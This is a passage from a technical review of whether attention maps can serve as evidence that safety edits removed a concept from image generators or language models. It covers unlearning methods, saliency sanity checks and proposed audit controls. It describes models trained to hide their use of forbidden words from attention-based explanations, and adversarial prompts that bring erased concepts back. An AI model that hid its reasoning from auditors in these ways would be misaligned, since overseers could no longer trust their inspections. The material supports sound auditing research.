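The numbers from the early debate, such as the τ of 0.37 for a recurrent film-review classifier, don't transfer to cross-attention in edited image generators such as Stable Diffusion. A classifier reduces a whole text to one label, so large changes inside it can leave the output untouched, while a picture has many details that could change. Hertz and colleagues used attention maps to control where things appeared in a picture, so shuffling those maps would probably change the output more than shuffling a classifier's attention weights. Attention may well explain an image's layout better than it explains a film review's label.

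The structural problems apply to models that produce pictures as well as those that produce labels, because they follow from how attention layers work and what passes through them. Information can mix between words, different attention maps can give the same output, and tokens that suppress the target can have high weights.

The trained adversaries show that two networks can attend to very different words and still perform a task equally well. So if an attention map changes after an edit, a developer can't assume that an ability changed too. But the adversaries were small classifiers trained to produce this result, so they show only that such cases exist, not how often an ordinary safety edit would produce them.

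The main argument for treating attention weights as explanations is weaker after an edit. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that the weights are meaningful because the network learned them together with the layers that use them. A value-only edit such as *SPEED* breaks that connection, so the edited model can keep attending to "horse" in a way that made sense only when the word produced a horse.

Their other defence, that an attention map can be one valid explanation among several, doesn't help an auditor either. It is reasonable for someone who wants to know why a review got a low score, but an auditor who wants to show that a concept is gone has to rule out the alternatives. If the model could also draw a horse using an end-of-text token or a description of a stable, a correct account of what the word "horse" does wouldn't show that the concept is gone.

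The two claims also differ in scope, since an explanation covers one output and a claim of removal covers every input in the test class. An auditor with perfectly faithful attention maps for a thousand prompts could explain those thousand outputs, but would still need some reason to think that the next prompt would not produce a horse.

Even if attention fully explained a model's answer, it would not show whether the model had lost a fact. In the persuaded language models, attention moved away from the correct option, and this explained the wrong answer. But the model had not lost the fact, because its weights had not changed and it answered correctly when the researchers removed the persuasive passage.

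Faithful attention weights could still help disprove a claim that an edit removed a concept. Suppose an auditor had shown that a head copies horse content into the picture. If the head still did this in the edited model, the claim would be false. If it stopped, the auditor would know only that this route was inactive for the prompts they tried.

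## Does attention still count as evidence when the edit was trained to change it?

Some safety edits train a model directly to put less attention on the target concept. If the attention map for "horse" is dark after such an edit, the developer knows that the training met its objective, but not whether it removed the concept. Methods differ in how directly they train the attention weights, which affects what an auditor can still use as evidence.

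### Training the map to go dark

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not*, introduced an early method of this kind for Stable Diffusion. It needs only a few pictures of the target. At each training step, the software picks a picture, adds noise to it and runs the network with a prompt that names the target. It then collects the target's cross-attention maps from every layer and adjusts the weights to reduce

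L = Σ ‖a‖²

where the sum runs over those maps and ‖a‖² adds up the squared attention weights in one map. As few as 35 steps can be enough, which takes about 30 seconds. The usual noise-prediction loss plays no part, so nothing in the training measures whether the network can still draw the target.

In the earlier three-token example, lowering the logit for "horse" would reduce this loss by 99.7%, but it reduced the horse content by only 44%.

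Zhang and colleagues define concept forgetting as "the disentanglement of concept prompts and visual contents", which is closer to disconnection than to removal. They measured it with textual inversion, which searches for the text embedding that best makes a model reproduce a given set of pictures. They ran the search on the original and edited models, then compared each resulting embedding with the embedding of the target's name. The similarity fell from 0.943 to 0.848 for Elon Musk, from 0.916 to 0.684 for Van Gogh, and only from 0.877 to 0.808 for horses.

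This test doesn't depend on attention maps, but it can't distinguish removing a concept from disconnecting it from its name. A lower score means the embedding that best describes the pictures has moved away from the name, which is what would happen if the name no longer evoked the target but some other input still did. The score doesn't measure whether the new embedding made the edited model draw Musk. This omission is strange because the paper rejects a simpler method, deleting the target's token from the vocabulary, on the grounds that inversion can recover the concept.

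*Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) later compared Forget-Me-Not with other methods for erasing "gun". Forget-Me-Not failed 26% of the time on the paper's basic test and 64% under UDA, an attack that optimises prompts to bring the erased concept back. UDA succeeded 20% of the time against ESD and 36% against UCE, neither of which trains the attention maps directly. Li and colleagues attribute Forget-Me-Not's failures to its dependence on attention to the prompt, which related or adversarial wording can get around. That is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the attention loss, because it covers one concept and the methods differ in other ways too.

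### Moving attention off the facts

Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, applied a similar idea to language models. Their method, Attention Shifting, first marks the words that carry facts in each text the model should forget. In well-formed sentences these are mostly nouns, verbs and names. In messier text, the method marks the words whose masking most changes the model's uncertainty. It then calculates how each head should distribute its attention after the edit:

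âⱼ = aⱼ(1 − λmⱼ) / Σₖ aₖ(1 − λmₖ)

Here aⱼ is the original weight on word j, mⱼ is 1 for a marked word and 0 for any other, and λ sets how strongly marked words are suppressed. If a position originally gives 0.6 of its attention to marked words and 0.4 to the rest, a λ of 0.99 changes these shares to 0.015 and 0.985.

The developers freeze the original weights and train adapters, which are small added sets of weights, to reduce

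L = α Σ KL(A ‖ Â) + (1 − α) Σ KL(A⁺ ‖ A′)

The first sum covers every layer and head on the texts to forget, and pulls the model's attention A towards the suppressed version Â. The second does the same on the texts the model should keep, pulling its current attention A′ towards the desired attention A⁺, which gives slightly more weight to the important words. Both sums contain only attention weights.

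The paper includes heat maps for a sentence about an invented author's parents. In the original model, words such as "chef" and "father" received high attention. In the edited model, much of that attention moved to function words and sentence boundaries. Tan and colleagues write that this demonstrates reduced reliance on memorised facts. But the loss measures the distance from this same pattern, so the heat map shows little beyond how well training reduced the loss. It would look the same if the model had found another way to use the facts.

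Their experiments also suggest that the size of the change in attention doesn't reliably show how much the model has forgotten. With λ at 0.2, the share for marked words in the example above would fall only from 0.6 to 0.545. Yet this setting reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones by 69.3%, compared with 98.8% with λ at 0.99. (At 0.2, the model also made up false answers 62% of the time.) The researchers explain that small changes in early layers can grow as they pass through later ones.

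The adapters normally act on the queries and keys. Applying them to the values instead reduced accuracy on the forgotten material by 97.9%, compared with 98.8% for the usual version. Since an adapter on the values doesn't change the attention weights in its own layer, comparing attention maps from the two versions would help show whether the forgetting depended on the shift in attention or only accompanied it.

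The main evidence for Attention Shifting comes from the model's answers. One test used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. After the model unlearned five authors, its answers about them scored 0.16 for overlap with the correct answers, where 1 is a perfect match. Accuracy on other invented authors rose by 0.06, to 0.76. In a separate test with reworded or noisy questions, the overlap stayed at or below 0.11.

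These results show good suppression, but the edited model does not behave like one that never saw the authors. It gives answers such as "Nobody knows," and it scored 0.17 for similarity to a model retrained without the authors, while a competing method scored 0.89. Tan and colleagues argue that a refusal is better than the plausible inventions a retrained model might produce. That may be right for a product, but it gives up one of the few available ways to compare the edit with real removal. They acknowledge that their method achieves "behavioural suppression rather than complete representational erasure", and that probing might expose what remains or fine-tuning might restore it.

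### Copying a model with flattened attention

Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, trained attention less directly. They made a frozen copy of the model, called the teacher, and divided its attention scores by a temperature τ before the softmax:

softmax(QKᵀ / (τ√d)) V

A temperature above 1 flattens the attention. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 1 normally give weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. At a temperature of 2.3, which the researchers used for TOFU, the weights become 0.48, 0.20 and 0.31. The teacher then becomes much worse at predicting factual words, but does better with grammatical words such as "is" and "the". Above a temperature of about 4, it almost always produces gibberish.

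The model that the developer will release, called the student, keeps the normal temperature. It learns to match the teacher's predictions on the texts to forget by reducing

L = (1/T) Σ KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student)

where each p is a set of probabilities for the next token and T is the number of tokens in the answer. A separate loss protects other knowledge. The student's own attention weights do not appear in either loss, so it can imitate the teacher by flattening its attention or by changing something else.

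The teacher shows that attention can be flattened without removing knowledge. Its attention is flat and it recalls the facts poorly, but it has the same weights as the original model, and setting τ back to 1 restores the original behaviour exactly.

The reverse can also happen. In a variant of the method meant to remove hazardous knowledge, Zare Zade and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's internal activations at layer 7 and updated only the feed-forward weights in layers 5 to 7, so the edit changed no attention weight matrices. For the same text, every attention map up to and including layer 5 must stay identical, because the model computes those maps before it reaches the first updated weights.

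In the language model Zephyr-7B, this edit lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 64.3% to 32.1%, and on questions about cyberattacks from 44.8% to 31.7%. With four options, guessing would score about 25%. Accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.5%. An auditor who looked for flattened attention in the early layers would wrongly conclude that the edit had no effect.

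On TOFU, unlearning a tenth of the authors with the standard version raised a combined forgetting score from 3.2 to 78.2 out of 100 and lowered general usefulness from 75.9 to 73.3. The results on MUSE, a benchmark for copyrighted text, are more mixed. The table gives the figures for a collection of books.

| Measure | Original | Edited | Retrained without the books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word recall | 99.7 | 5.3 | 14.4 |
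| Knowledge of the books | 47.1 | 28.6 | 30.3 |
| Privacy leakage | −57.3 | −51.0 | 0 |

Privacy leakage measures how well an attacker can tell from the model's probabilities that the books were in its training data, relative to the retrained model. A score near zero is best, and a large negative score means the model has not forgotten enough. The edited model stopped reciting the books and answered questions about them much as the retrained model did, but its leakage score barely changed. On news articles, the score overshot zero, going from −99.8 to 59.6.

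These tests all use the model's answers or probabilities. The researchers did not try to restore the facts by retraining, or look for them in the edited model's internal activations.

### Low attention on words the model still uses

The clearest evidence against auditing with a trained attention statistic comes from models whose developers made them hide what they were using. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

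R = −λ log(1 − Σ αᵢmᵢ)

Here αᵢ is the attention weight on word i, and mᵢ is 1 if the word is forbidden and 0 otherwise. The penalty is close to zero when the forbidden words receive almost no attention, and grows without limit as their combined share approaches 100%. The rest of the loss still rewards correct answers.

The researchers used four tasks in which the forbidden words were useful. The first was to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies, with gender words forbidden, in data where most surgeons were men. The second was to identify a person's gender from a biography, with pronouns forbidden. The third was to judge whether a film review was positive, with an irrelevant sentence added and every word of the original review forbidden. The fourth was to predict university admission from a reference letter, with the student's rank and percentile forbidden.

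The table shows the results for the language model BERT. Each attention figure is the largest share of its attention that any head put on the forbidden words, so an auditor who checked every head separately would still have found almost nothing.

| Task | Attention before | Attention after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy without the forbidden words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 99.7% | under 0.001% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 95.0% |
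| Gender | 99.7% | under 0.001% | 100% | 99.9% | 72.8% |
| Film reviews | 96.2% | under 0.01% | 90.8% | 90.7% | 50.4% |
| Reference letters | 28.9% | 0.6% | 74.7% | 76.7% | 68.2% |

Without the film review, BERT could only guess, so a model with 90.7% accuracy almost certainly used it.

Pruthi and colleagues traced how smaller networks did this. A recurrent network moved the information into neighbouring words before the attention layer. When the researchers set its attention on pronouns to exactly zero, it still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time. A simpler network that processed each word separately could not move information this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had made the forbidden words' vectors longer, so that a tiny attention weight still delivered enough information. Weighting attention by the length of the value vectors could reveal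 this lengthening, but not the movement of information between words.

Reducing attention to the information sometimes reduced performance too. On the film reviews, the recurrent network's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6% as attention on the review fell from 77.7% to 0.04%. In English-to-German translation, a moderate penalty cut attention on the matching source words from 20.6% to 7.0%, but lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, only from 24.4 to 23.7. A stronger penalty cut attention to 1.1% and BLEU to 20.6.

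The researchers also showed highlighted biographies to three graduate students, who judged 50 predictions from each version of the occupation model. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with the original attention and none with the manipulated attention, although both models used gender to reach about 96% accuracy. They rated how well the highlighted words explained the manipulated model's predictions at 2.67 out of 4, not far below the 3.00 they gave the original.

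The study was very small, with only three people. Gender was also not essential for most of the biographies, since deleting the gender words lowered this model's accuracy by only about three percentage points. The words still highlighted, such as "medicine", probably did drive many of the predictions. The highlighting misled the students by leaving something out, and a dark map for "horse" could mislead an auditor in the same way.

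### Checks that training has not already settled

Pruthi and colleagues rewarded their models for continuing to use the forbidden words, but a developer who erases horses has no reason to reward the model for drawing horses. Their results therefore show that a model can satisfy an attention loss and keep using the information, but not how often this happens in ordinary safety edits. However, most edits reward the model for preserving related concepts, and much of what it needs to draw a horse also helps it draw a cow.

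A method that trains attention may also remove something from the model, because its loss can change weights far from the attention map. When Zhang and colleagues let Forget-Me-Not update the whole U-Net, some models lost the ability to produce normal pictures before they had forgotten the target. Developers of these methods also rely mostly on pictures, answers and benchmark scores, so they would keep most of their evidence if the attention maps were discarded. However, that evidence mainly supports suppression rather than removal.

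A statistic is not an independent check on an edit if training optimised it or something closely tied to it. In a U-Net, for example, training that lowers the target token's share of attention also raises the other tokens' combined share, so reporting both changes would count the same evidence twice. The same applies to outputs. Attention Smoothing Unlearning trains the student model's predictions on the texts it is meant to forget, so a low score on those texts partly reflects what the model was trained to do.

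| Method | What training optimised | What this already settles | A more independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | Attention on the target's tokens | Mass on the target and on the rest of the prompt | Whether attacks bring the target back |
| Attention Shifting | Attention on the texts to forget | Comparisons of attention maps for those texts | Answers to reworded questions |
| Attention Smoothing Unlearning | Predictions on the texts to forget | Scores for the same texts | Privacy leakage, or questions in a new format |

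An attention statistic that the edit was trained to change can still show that the training failed. For example, the map for "horse" may stay bright after training to darken it. Maps for new prompts can also show whether the change in attention extends beyond the training examples. Neither result shows whether the model can still draw a horse.

*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), which presents a more recent attention-based method, tested its model against existing adversarial attacks without having optimised it to resist such attacks. This is a better test because a good result would show more than success at the training objective. Results from the same attacks would be weaker evidence for AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarial prompts.

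## What tests should an attention statistic pass before an audit relies on it?

Even when training doesn't target an attention statistic, it may reflect something other than the concept. An attention map for "horse" might mostly reflect where large objects usually appear in a picture, or how badly an edit disrupted the network. Saliency maps have a similar problem, and the tests researchers devised for them are a good starting point for attention maps.

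### Destroying what the model learned

A picture that explains what a network has learned should change when someone destroys that learning. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two tests for image classifiers.

The first test replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the saliency map at each stage with the original. A second version of this test randomised one layer at a time and kept the rest, to show which layers a map depended on. The second test shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network could only guess the labels of new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

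Plain gradients, which measure how much a label's score responds to each pixel, changed in both tests, as did Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation failed both. It also computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Its maps looked the same however many layers the researchers randomised, and they still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant even when the model had trained on shuffled labels. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, also failed.

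Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, gave mixed results. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers in Inception v3, a network that labels photographs, the outline of a bird was still visible in both methods' maps. But the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, lost all relation to the original signs almost at once.

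The outline remains visible because both methods multiply the gradient by the picture, or by something close to it. Suppose four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8, and the two bright ones form the digit. If the trained network's gradients are 3, −2, 2 and −1, the products are 0, 0, 1.8 and −0.8. With random gradients of −1, 4, −1 and 2, they become 0, 0, −0.9 and 1.6. A plot of the absolute values shows the digit's two pixels in both maps.

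A network's design can also produce a convincing map without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one convolutional layer, which slides a small filter over the image. The gradient at each pixel depends on which nearby units are active. That pattern of active units is the same across plain areas but changes at edges, so the map traces the edges. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures much like those of guided backpropagation. A person who sees the outline of a bird in such a map may well conclude that the network was responding to the bird.

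A method like guided backpropagation would be useless for auditing a safety edit, because it could give the same picture for the original and edited models whatever the edit had done. The papers on classifier unlearning used Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which both responded to the tests. That counts only slightly in their favour, because a heatmap can respond to the final layer's weights and still fail to show what earlier layers retain, as in the example of the facial and wall patterns.

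### How much is a pass worth?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that sanity check results depend on the task as well as on the saliency method. In the standard set of handwritten digits, the digit is the only object in each image, so a random network's map and a correct map of the trained network may both highlight it. The two maps would then look alike even if the method was perfectly sensitive to the model.

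Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which trained and untrained networks should highlight different things. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to spot the damaged ones. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one determine the label. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and untrained networks, and only the espresso stood out in the trained network's map. Plain gradients did equally well. The evidence is mostly example maps, but it shows that guided backpropagation does not always ignore the model. Yona and Greenfeld still agree that nobody should use a method that does. They worry that a carefully chosen task may make the test so easy that it can't separate good methods from bad ones.

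The centred subjects that caused problems in *SPARE* also put the attention map for almost any main noun in the same place, whether before or after an edit. Prompts such as "a horse to the left of a barn" would make a better test, because a map that locates the horse has to differ from one that locates the barn.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a map can also pass for a bad reason. Researchers often compare two maps A and B with a measure called SSIM, which contains the factor

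(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. A low value means that the maps differ, which counts as a pass. If both maps are pure noise, their covariance is about zero, so the factor is close to its minimum. A method that ignored the model and drew random dots would get an almost perfect score.

Binder and colleagues also explain why a good map might fail the randomisation test. Some networks have connections that skip layers, so much of the signal bypasses a randomised layer. In one such network, ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 possible labels stayed correlated with the originals after randomisation, so a faithful map should change little too. When the researchers instead blurred parts of the picture and watched how the prediction changed, guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients,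 which reverses the ranking from the randomisation test.

Later work gives more reason to repeat the test on each model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tried four saliency methods on three networks that find objects in photographs, and scored how strongly each method's maps responded to randomisation. One network scored 7 with all four methods, while another scored 1 with two of them and 5 with the others. The results also varied with the type of object. These scores rest on visual judgements of only 15 detections, but they suggest that a pass on one network is weak evidence of a pass on another. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, likewise found that conclusions from images did not carry over directly to text. The review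 *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes passing the randomisation check as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be correct.

### Would an attention map pass?

An attention statistic would probably change if the tester randomised all the model's weights. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised a small attention-based image classifier layer by layer, and the attention maps degraded. The paper uses its own method to build the maps, so other kinds of attention map could behave differently.

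Randomising one component at a time would be more revealing for an image generator. Random key matrices would wreck the maps, but random value matrices, like a value-only edit, would leave the first layer's map at the first step unchanged. An auditor could also randomise only the U-Net's last convolution, which turns the features into an estimate of the noise. The model could then no longer generate a recognisable image, but every attention map at the first step would stay the same because the network computes them all before that layer. The maps would drift only at later steps.

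A tester must also decide what counts as a random model. *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (2023) describes a way to choose starting weights so that an untrained network's attention maps look somewhat like those of a trained one. A statistic might seem to detect learning because it distinguishes a trained network from an ordinary random one, yet fail to distinguish the trained network from one initialized this way.

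Using many random models helps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title alludes to a brain scan that seemed to find activity in a dead fish, treats the comparison as a hypothesis test. The tester computes the statistic on B randomised models and counts the number b that give a result at least as extreme as the real model's. The p-value is then

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

If none of 19 random models produces a result as extreme as the observed one, p is 0.05, and with 99 random models it is 0.01. A small p-value means that random computation rarely produces such a result, but it doesn't show that the statistic measures the concept of horses.

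*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) shows the value of this comparison in language models. The researchers set a threshold for deciding whether a head's weights linked words in a particular relation. In GPT-2 XL, 250 of the 1,200 heads passed, but only 5 did when the researchers replaced the weights with random matrices of the same size and similar spread. In five other models, no random matrix passed. They studied the weights that determine a head's output, not its attention map, but an erasure paper could report a false-alarm rate for attention in the same way.

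### What can attention maps predict?

Attention maps carry information about the picture a model is making. In the standard validation of word maps, Tang and colleagues generated 100 pictures from ordinary captions and 100 from captions with the nouns swapped at random. They outlined the objects by hand and compared the outlines with masks made from the attention maps. They scored the overlap as intersection over union, averaged over objects and expressed as a percentage.

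The attention masks did well for maps that nobody had trained to outline objects. On the ordinary captions, for common types of object, they scored 64.8, compared with 20.4 for a mask covering the whole picture, 35.8 for the better of two segmentation programs trained without labels, and 84.0 for the best program trained on labelled outlines. On the captions with swapped nouns, which gave odd combinations the model had probably never seen, the attention masks still scored 60.8.

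But Tang and colleagues outlined only nouns that were present in the picture, so their scores measure how well a map locates an object the model has drawn. They don't show what the map looks like when the object is missing, which is the case that mostly concerns an erasure audit. Tang and colleagues also asked people to rate how well maps matched words. More than 90% of the ratings for nouns, verbs and adjectives were fair or better, but these ratings measure how plausible the maps look. Xiao and Legrady, who used the same kind of map, warn that viewers may mistake it for proof of a causal link.

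*Open-Vocabulary Attention Maps with Token Optimization for Semantic Segmentation in Diffusion Models* (2024) makes attention maps for words that are not in the prompt, in order to find objects that the prompt does not name. An auditor could use such a map to look for a horse in a picture of a stable when the prompt doesn't mention one. But the added word plays no part in generating the picture, so its map shows which image positions match the word, not what caused them to look that way.

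#### Predicting quality before the picture is finished

In *Diffusion Probe*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether early attention maps predict the quality of the final picture. They trained a small network that takes the maps for all the words in a prompt and predicts the finished picture's score from ImageReward, a model of human preferences. They trained it on 15,000 captions, tested it on another 5,000, and generated each picture in 25 steps.

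The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores, and the AUC. The AUC is the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen good picture above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Step | SDXL correlation | SDXL AUC | FLUX correlation | FLUX AUC | Qwen-Image correlation | Qwen-Image AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
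| 1 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The paper's abstract reports an AUC above 0.9, but only FLUX reached that in these tests. Still, a fifth of the way through generation, the maps already predict quality well in all three models. At the first step they predict it poorly, and in SDXL the AUC is close to chance. (The correlation of 0.49 in the same row seems odd given that AUC, and the paper does not explain it.) *SPARE* relied partly on first-step maps, which seem to be the least informative.

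Some of this success may come from differences between prompts. A crowded prompt tends to give a worse picture, and its maps also look different, so the predictor could do well by recognising hard prompts. A further experiment avoids this by starting ten pictures from the same prompt with different seeds and finishing only the one with the best prediction. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 in SDXL, but only from 1.02 to 1.06 in FLUX. Either the predictor is worse at comparing seeds than prompts, or the seed matters less in FLUX.

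None of these models had undergone a safety edit. Cui and colleagues report that scattered early attention tends to precede a missing object, which is the reverse of the pattern Saha and colleagues found after edits. A predictor trained on unedited models could therefore make reversed predictions about edited ones. The method would transfer more easily. Researchers could train the same small network on maps from edited models to predict whether an auditor later restored the target, instead of predicting the quality score.

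#### Weakening heads in order

Both of those studies only observed attention, but Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) also changed it in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*. They first worked out which of the 128 cross-attention heads in Stable Diffusion 1.4 respond to each of 34 types of visual concept, such as animals, colours and materials. While the model generated a picture, they gave each head one word for each type, such as "dog" for animals. For each head, the type whose word received the most attention scored a point. They repeated this at all 50 steps for 2,100 prompts. From the points, they built a "head relevance vector" for each concept, made up of 128 numbers that measure how relevant each head is to it.

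They then tested the vectors by weakening heads one after another. To weaken a head, they multiplied its attention to every word in the prompt by −2, so the head subtracted the words' content instead of adding it. For a prompt about a copper object, the copper look disappeared after they weakened the 11 most relevant heads, but when they started with the least relevant heads, it lasted until they had weakened 71.

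To measure this over many pictures, they plotted how well the picture matched the word as they weakened more heads, and calculated the area between the curves for the two orders. A larger area means the vector ranks heads better. Averaged over six types of concept, the area was 10.12 for the relevance vectors and 0.62 for three random orders. The advantage was least convincing for materials, which include copper, because the area was 6.63 and one of the random orders reached 5.85.

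This is the best evidence of the three that attention influences a picture, because the researchers changed the attention and the picture changed with it. But it implies little about stored capacity, since the model's weights stayed the same and multiplying the attention by 1 again would bring the copper back. The heads needed to draw copper from the word "copper" may not be where the model stores what copper looks like.

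### Five controls for an erasure audit

An auditor needs to test the statistic on models where it is already known whether the concept was removed, because good predictions about pictures do not establish that the statistic can detect removal. For a statistic meant to detect whether a model can still draw horses, a useful set of models would contain at least the following.

| Control | Can the network still draw horses? | What the statistic should do |
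|---|---|---|
| Original model | Yes | Indicate that the horse is present, across many prompts and seeds |
| Randomised model | No, and it can't draw anything else | Move well outside the original's range, for "field" as well as "horse" |
| Edit that removes an unrelated concept, such as castles | Yes | Stay within the original's range |
| Edit known only to suppress horses | Yes | Still indicate that the horse is present |
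| Model never trained on horses | No | Indicate that the horse is absent |

Attention varies with the prompt and the seed, so the auditor has to measure that variation in the original model before deciding that an edited model's reading is unusually low.

A randomised model can give the word "horse" more attention than the trained model does, even though it can't draw a horse. If random keys and queries produce scores near zero, softmax spreads the attention almost evenly over CLIP's 77 tokens, and each gets about 1.3%. If the start-of-text token takes 95% of the attention in the trained model, the other 76 tokens share 5%, and "horse" could easily get less than 1.3%. An auditor who assumed that low attention means a concept is absent would then wrongly conclude that the trained model lacks the concept and the randomised model has it.

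Erasing castles is a check for side effects, since fine-tuning can disturb attention throughout a network. If it also lowers the reading for horses, the statistic can detect that the model was edited, but not which concept was edited. The auditor should erase both concepts with the same method, because different methods change attention in different ways.

The edit that only suppresses horses is the most important control, and it is fairly easy to make. A developer can add software that replaces the text vector for "horse" with the vector for "barn" before it reaches the U-Net. Ordinary prompts stop producing horses, but the U-Net's weights haven't changed, so it must still be able to draw them. A second version could use Park and colleagues' method to weaken the attention heads most relevant to animals. A third could be an edited model from which someone has already recovered horses.

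Most attention statistics would probably fail this control. After the vector swap, the position that once held "horse" gets the attention map for "barn". After the head weakening, the attention that reaches the picture from the animal word falls or turns negative. Both changes are what people expect from a successful erasure. A statistic should pass all three versions of the control, because each suppresses horses in a different way.

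A model that never learned horses shows what attention looks like when the concept is absent, and its map for "horse" may not be dark. Stable Diffusion takes its text encoder from CLIP, which learned about horses separately. If developers retrained only the image network on pictures without horses, the encoder would still produce a vector for "horse" that resembles the one for "cow". The image network might attend to it strongly and draw something like a cow. For a clean control, developers would have to decide whether the encoder should also be trained without horses. They would also need to remove the pictures of horses, not just the word from the captions, and train several such models, since training runs can differ by chance. This should be feasible with a small generator.

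A statistic that passed every control except the suppression edit could still help predict what a model will draw, but it could not support a claim that a safety edit removed a concept.

### Has anyone run such a set?

No published study appears to have run all five controls on an attention statistic for an image generator. Researchers studying unlearning in language models have come closer, but they tested other statistics.

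Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, trained 30 small language models on facts about invented authors and 30 on similar text without those facts. They again used the AUC to score how well 12 measures of unlearning separated the two groups. ROUGE, which counts the words an answer shares with the correct one, scored only 0.79, partly because a model can match the wording of an answer without knowing the fact. They also compressed unlearned models, or briefly retrained them on the forgotten facts, and checked how the measures changed. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) uses the same two groups of models to test measures for systems that handle both pictures and text.

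Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, extended the comparison to 20 measures, none of them an attention statistic. Their own measure performed best, with an AUC of 0.971. They run the original model on a question and replace its activations at one layer with those of the edited model. If the probability of the right answer drops, the edited model's activations lack something needed for the answer. They then divide this drop by the drop they get using a model never trained on the fact. They limit the ratio to between 0 and 1 and average it over the layers that matter, so a score of 1 means that, by this measure, the edited model retains no more of the fact than the model never trained on it.

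They also tested the score on models that had never seen part of the material. In a model with a billion parameters, the score was 0.153 with 10% of the facts unseen and 0.496 with half unseen. An image researcher could build a similar scale from generators trained on all, half or none of the available horse pictures.

Measures that read a model's internals did not always perform well. The worst of the 20 measures, with an AUC of 0.648, was CKA, which compares the overall arrangement of activations in two models. Several measures that use only the model's answers or probabilities did far better, including one with an AUC of 0.947. Attention statistics also come from inside the model, and nobody has shown whether they would rank nearer the top or the bottom.

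The AUC is an incomplete test for audits, however, because none of the 60 models had gone through an unlearning edit. They had either learned the facts or never seen them, so a measure could separate the two groups perfectly and still mistake suppression for removal. Compressing or retraining edited models addresses part of this problem. Testing the measure on edits known to suppress knowledge without removing it would address the problem directly.

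### From a low reading to a probability

The controls would also supply error rates, which an auditor needs to judge how strongly a low reading suggests that an edit removed its target. As a hypothetical example, if 20% of safety edits remove their target, and low attention appears after 90% of those edits and 60% of the edits that leave the target in the network, then a low reading raises the probability of removal from 20% to only about 27%.

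Out of 1,000 edits, 200 remove the target, and 180 of these give a low reading. The other 800 leave the target in place, and 480 of them give a low reading too. So there are 660 low readings in all, and the target is gone in 180 of them:

180 / (180 + 480) = 0.27

Nearly every true removal produces a low reading, but low readings are only one and a half times as common after a removal as after a failed edit. A low reading therefore raises the probability that the edit removed the concept from 20% to 27%.

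In this example, a high reading is better evidence that an edit failed than a low reading is that it worked. A high reading appears in 20 of the removals and 320 of the failures, so it lowers the probability of removal from 20% to about 6%.

A low reading would make removal 90% likely only if it appeared in no more than 2.5% of the failures. Checking more prompts would not easily raise the probability to 90%. Five independent low readings would raise it to only about 65%, and readings from one edited model are far from independent. If an edit darkened the attention map for "horse" without removing horses, it would probably do so for all five prompts.

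The 60% would be uncertain. If an auditor tested ten edits known to suppress a concept without removing it, and six gave low readings, the true rate could plausibly be between about 26% and 88%. The probability of removal after a low reading would then be between 20% and 46%, even if the other two figures were exactly right.

The rates also apply only to edits like those in the control set. If training directly lowered attention to the target, almost every edit would give a low reading, so the probability of removal would stay close to 20%.

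## Can a probe show that a concept is gone?

Attention statistics describe how a model routes information, not what that information is. A probe, which is a small classifier that detects a property in the model's activations, is a more direct test. It can still detect information that the model never uses, and it can miss information encoded in a way that is too complex for the classifier to detect.

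### Training a probe

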